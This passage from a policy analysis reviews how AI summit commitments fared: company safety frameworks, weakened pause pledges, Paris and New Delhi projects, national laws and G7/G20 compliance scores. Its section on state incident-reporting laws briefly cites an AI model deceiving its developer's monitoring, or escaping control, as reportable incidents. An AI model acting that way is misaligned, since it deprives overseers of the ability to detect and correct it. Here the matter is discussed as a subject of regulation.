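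Two of the findings bear directly on the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Measures against loss of control were especially thin, and often only described research still to be done. The scores cover what companies wrote down, so a company may be more or less careful in practice.

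The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, but it had seven outside experts grade the companies' safety frameworks. The grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The experts also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

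That retreat matters more than the missing documents. When the commitments came out, the UK government's headline points included the promise not to develop or deploy models with unmanageable risks. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, but a company that pauses alone could lose its lead. This promise therefore needs enforcement the most, and no government had agreed to enforce it. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as a pause.

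According to RUSI, the official programme at the next summit, in Paris, included no follow-up on the companies' promise to publish. A civil society group, rather than the host, released a tracker after the deadline had passed.

### What became of the Paris and New Delhi projects

The largest project in the 2025 Paris statement was a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meant to help with data, computing power, training and openness. Krishnamurthy lists nine founding countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Current AI, the foundation created for this purpose, started with about $400 million in pledges from governments, charitable foundations and companies.

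The sum pledged to Current AI is large, in the same range as the £240 million that Britain plans to spend on its institute over four years, although a pledge is less certain than a ministry's budget. The statement probably had little to do with the pledge. Current AI launched at the summit, so its backers must have agreed on the money beforehand, and the summit gave them a date and an audience for the launch. Only nine of the 58 states that signed the statement were founders of the platform, and signing did not commit the other 49 to contribute anything to it.

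The International Energy Agency (IEA) also opened the observatory on AI's energy use, in April 2025. An accompanying report projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. Such figures are useful for planning power grids. The causal link to the statement is again weak, because signatories only "welcomed" the observatory and the IEA had already held a large conference on energy and AI in December 2024. The United States and Britain, which refused to sign, are IEA members and have the same access to its data as France does.

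The signatories recognised a need to better understand AI's effect on jobs through a network of observatories. They did not specify how many members the network would have or when it would first publish. Linking a few research centres that already studied the subject would be enough to comply. Since it is nearly impossible to fall short of this, compliance is not very informative.

The New Delhi projects are even harder to judge. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for widening access to computing power and other resources. The declaration gives neither the Charter nor the Trusted AI Commons a budget, deadline or responsible body, and both are less than ten months old. A fair test in 2027 would be whether the Commons holds tools that a regulator in a city such as Nairobi or Dhaka uses, and whether anyone received computing power because of the Charter.

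The companies' New Delhi commitments on usage data and multilingual testing are easier to check because they call for publications. Anthropic had already been publishing data on how people use its models for a year, so it had to do little new to meet the usage commitment. The testing commitment lets each company choose its own tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Even so, a test of medical advice in Bengali or Swahili would be useful, including to safety researchers.

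The way a declaration frames AI risk is therefore a weak guide to whether its commitments are carried out. The energy observatory and the safety report exist because an organisation with staff took charge of them. The wording of the commitments on thresholds and labour observatories hindered progress because it let everyone wait for someone else to act.

### National laws

If declarations become binding law, some of their content should appear in legislation. All five jurisdictions below signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they have since taken quite different approaches to legislation.

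| Jurisdiction | Main measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Proposed in April 2021, in force since August 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | An earlier bill was in committee by February 2023; passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No dedicated AI law | Hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second |
| India | Guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws | Published in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit |
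| United States | A presidential order, then state laws | Order signed two days before Bletchley and revoked in January 2025; California's law signed in September 2025 |

The Bletchley declaration influenced the wording of the EU's AI Act, but it was not the reason for the law. The Act had been proposed more than two years before the summit, and the European Parliament had asked for rules on general-purpose models in June 2023. One of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose attributes to "international approaches" a concern about "unintended issues of control", and repeats the declaration's phrase on the subject word for word. The negotiators settled the Act's rules on the most capable models in December 2023, a month after the summit, and seem to have borrowed the summit's description of the danger. The paragraph imposes no duty, but courts and officials use such paragraphs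 to interpret the duties elsewhere in a law.

South Korea already had an AI bill before it hosted a summit, and it passed its law seven months after the event. Hosting may have helped speed this up. Britain hosted one summit and co-hosted another but still has no AI law, so its institute depends on developers agreeing to let it test their models. India has so far preferred guidance to new legislation, which is consistent with the voluntary approach of the New Delhi declaration.

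In the United States, President Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order came out just before the Bletchley Declaration, so it was not a result of it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, even though the United States had signed the declaration. California and New York, which have never signed an international declaration on AI, then adopted some of the most detailed rules on frontier risk anywhere.

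Summits have most plausibly influenced laws through the commitments that companies made at them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice, one way for developers to comply with the AI Act, requires its signatories to give their frameworks to EU officials. Without the Seoul commitments, fewer companies would have had such a framework, and legislators would have found it harder to argue that writing one was reasonable. Mistral, which ignored its voluntary promise, has signed the Code and may now have to write a framework for any model that the Act classes as a systemic risk.

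California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A violation is easier to prove when a company has made a precise promise than when it has written "as appropriate". The law could therefore reward the vagueness that reviewers complain about, unless regulators also set minimum contents for frameworks, as the EU's Code tries to do.

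According to the Future of Life Institute, California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York law gives them 72 hours. Both require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer's monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Ministers at the Seoul summit had worried about the same behaviour. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, so the laws require more of at least one leading developer than it had promised.

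Official documents seldom mention the later summit declarations. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union circulated the Commission's review of a year of digital diplomacy as *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026). The review mentions the Global Digital Compact, the UN's Dialogue on AI, the G7 and the G20, but not the Paris or New Delhi declarations, though the EU had endorsed both. The omission may mean little, since the review covers undersea cables and roaming charges as well as AI. Still, the Commission was looking for achievements to list, and it included an office for technology workers that the EU opened in India in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

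### What compliance scores measure

Two research groups at the University of Toronto have tried to measure systematically how far G7 and G20 members keep their summit promises. They pick some of a summit's promises and search public sources for what each member did in the following months. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or for acting against the promise. The groups then average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0 percent, 0 becomes 50 and +1 becomes 100.

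At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, more than two years before the AI summit there, G20 leaders promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members full marks for compliance, including China, Russia and the United States.

G20 members have fully met only 54 percent of their promises over the years, compared with 62 percent for the G7 (Rapson and Kirton 2024). The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* gives an average score of 70 percent for 13 promises made a year after the one on AI governance. So either governments cared unusually strongly about AI governance, or the AI promise was unusually easy to keep.

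The scoring rules point to the second explanation. A member needed one action that promoted cooperation and one that furthered discussion of international rules. Neither had to be new, and verbal affirmation could count. Argentina's record includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and the UN General Assembly's adoption of the American resolution on AI in March 2024. That resolution passed without a vote, so any member state that didn't object could claim some credit for it. Raina and Batra applied their rules consistently, but the promise they were scoring was to keep talking, which governments were going to do anyway.

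The G7 scores are more varied. Leaders made 148 commitments at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of them. Two were mainly about AI, one on helping smaller businesses adopt it and the other on using it in energy systems. Both scored 88 percent, compared with an average of 80 percent for all 20. Six of the eight members, counting the EU, complied fully with each AI commitment and two complied partially.

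A promise to help poorer countries close digital divides scored slightly higher, at 94 percent. The Trump administration accepted this promise, which cited the Global Digital Compact by name, and received full marks for it. In the inclusion frame, at least, a later text built on an earlier nonbinding one.

None of the 20 commitments concerned frontier risk. In *G7 France*, Scott counts 70 technology commitments at the 2025 summit, just over 67 percent of them about AI. Only two of those roughly 47 AI commitments were scored, which is a small sample. Over the longer run, Scott puts G7 compliance on digital subjects at 74 percent, slightly below the 78 percent average across all subjects.

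At Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised a roadmap for a market in critical minerals, with criteria for minimum standards. No member fully complied, and the promise scored 31 percent, the lowest score from that summit. In the same set, a promise to "continue to work with" developing countries on infrastructure scored 100 percent. The roadmap was a specific document that somebody could ask to see, whereas the infrastructure promise described what members were already doing. The Seoul pledge on thresholds also called for a specific document, while most of the New Delhi declaration describes what its signatories were already doing.
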